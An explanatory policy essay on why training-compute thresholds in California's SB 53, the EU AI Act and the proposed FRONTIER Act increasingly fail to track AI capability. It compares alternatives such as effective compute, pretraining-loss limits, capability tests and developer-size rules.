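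Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model learns some of what the large one learned with much more compute. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the small one takes 5 × 10²⁴. One could argue that the small model's total should include some of the large model's compute. A recital in the EU Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention data from another model, so the small model probably stays far below the threshold.

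Training after the main run can also have effects out of proportion to its cost. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, while fine-tuning usually uses only about 1% as much compute as the main run. A model that took 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one that took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, although its official total would rise by only 1%. Including this stage in the total, as both Europe and California do, therefore fixes little when the stage is cheap. (It matters more now that some companies do reinforcement learning on a very large scale.)

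A model can perform better by computing for longer when someone uses it, as OpenAI's o3 did on the ARC puzzles, and none of that computation counts as training.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as saying that many "used considerably less" and reports that the figures include reinforcement learning. So these models fall below California's threshold under the law's method of counting.

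Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains. He thinks a developer might be able to continue its research at full speed and stay at the frontier without ever using 10²⁶ operations on one model, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research. Companies need it for experiments and for making training data, but a count of the operations that went into one finished model leaves out the experiments.

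Anthropic said "most", so its strongest models may have used more compute, as a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out. If one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's SB 53. But the law requires the risk plan and the reports on new models only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release its other models without them.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models if used alone. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

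The public can verify little about training compute because most laboratories keep it secret. Before the disclosure, outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. The same commenter had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and revised his estimate after the announcement. A regulator with access to a cloud company's records could make better estimates, but only if it knew which operations belonged to which model.

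backslashN worries about the consequences for an international slowdown. Some proposals depend on monitoring every data centre large enough to train a dangerous model, and smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be sufficient. The commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take, and guessed that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

### Are developers avoiding the threshold?

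A developer that wanted to escape SB 53 could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If many did this, we would expect models to cluster just below 10²⁶, much as taxpayers' reported incomes cluster just below the point where a higher tax begins. Developers don't publish their totals, so outsiders can't check for this. There is no good public evidence that any developer has kept a model below a threshold for legal reasons.

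The available evidence suggests that Anthropic hasn't kept its models just under the threshold. Models that used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations are not clustered there. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which a company hiding under the current one would be unlikely to do. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

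Developers also have a much stronger reason to economise on training compute than SB 53, which mainly requires them to publish documents. A company that needs fewer operations can train a better model for the same money. So the link between compute and capability has probably drifted without developers trying to avoid the threshold, and anyone who still takes 10²⁶ to mean "as powerful as the models lawmakers had in mind" is misreading it. Developers could later start trying to stay below a threshold if crossing it had more serious consequences. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the government fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, and would require the very largest to submit to continuing outside assessment.

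### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they think it is the best available way to decide which models regulators should examine first. Developers would then have to test those models, and the results would determine which precautions each model needs. On this view, it matters little if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, because its developer can show that it is harmless and drop the precautions.

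In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute is a good guide to risk at all and warns that fixed thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for, and that existing rules mostly use them to trigger scrutiny, not to decide what a developer may do.

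A compute threshold used as a filter doesn't have to be accurate in both directions. Suppose 20 of 100 new models need careful examination. A low threshold that selects 50 models, including all 20, leads to 30 unnecessary examinations. A high threshold that selects 12 of the 20 and no other models looks much more precise, but it misses eight. Later tests can clear the 30 models that were selected unnecessarily, but nobody will test the eight that were missed.

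As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold misses more of the models that need examining. The argument for compute as a filter therefore supports a low threshold that officials keep lowering, but California has a high one that only the legislature can change. Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up well for California's threshold of 10²⁶, but less clearly for Europe's 10²⁵, since a model can be well below California's threshold and still above Europe's. Heim and Koessler themselves recommended updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the link between compute and capability weakens.

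### Other ways to choose the models

The easiest change is to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. The investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that uses the lower number, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His worry is reasonable for a rule that covers companies of any size, since computing gets cheaper every year and more companies can afford to reach the threshold, but Anthropic describes its proposal as one for large developers. A bigger weakness is that the tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress at sixfold gains a year.

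Regulators could instead adjust for progress by counting "effective compute". If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations with methods six times as efficient as those of a reference year, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this would track risk better, but it is much harder to measure. The regulator would have to know how much each of a company's secret improvements helped, and that would vary from task to task.

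OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index (137 compared with 149). A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

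According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a developer could also easily make its loss look worse without making the finished product worse, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of training. To get a worse score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or deceive the evaluators. Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch that.

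Capability tests are closer than training compute to what lawmakers care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as a less direct one. A law could require developers to test whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers, and attach duties to the result. But developers can't test a model before it exists, and a low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess dangerous capabilities, but only in models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so compute still determines which models are assessed.

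Rules based on a developer's size avoid that dependence if they apply without a compute threshold. Accountants already audit revenue and spending, and a better algorithm doesn't immediately change either. The FRONTIER Act would put a developer in its middle tier if the developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The top-tier figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. But the bill applies these tests only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that spent $10 billion on research but used no more than 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train each model would belong to no tier.

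Without the compute condition, such a company would have to test its best models however it had trained them. The weakness of a size rule is that it misses powerful models once they become cheap to train. If a model costs $100 million to train today, sixfold yearly gains in training efficiency bring the cost of an equally capable one down to $2.8 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A small company or a criminal group could then build what only the largest companies can build now. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had the same problem. According to the California Assembly, from 2027 it would have covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, though an agency could have set the compute threshold.

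Combining these approaches seems better than using any one alone. Large developers would test their most capable models regardless of how much compute went into training them, and a low, regularly updated compute threshold would cover developers that regulators hadn't heard of. Whether California moves in this direction depends partly on its Department of Technology, which has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the answer is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, whereas capability tests do badly.
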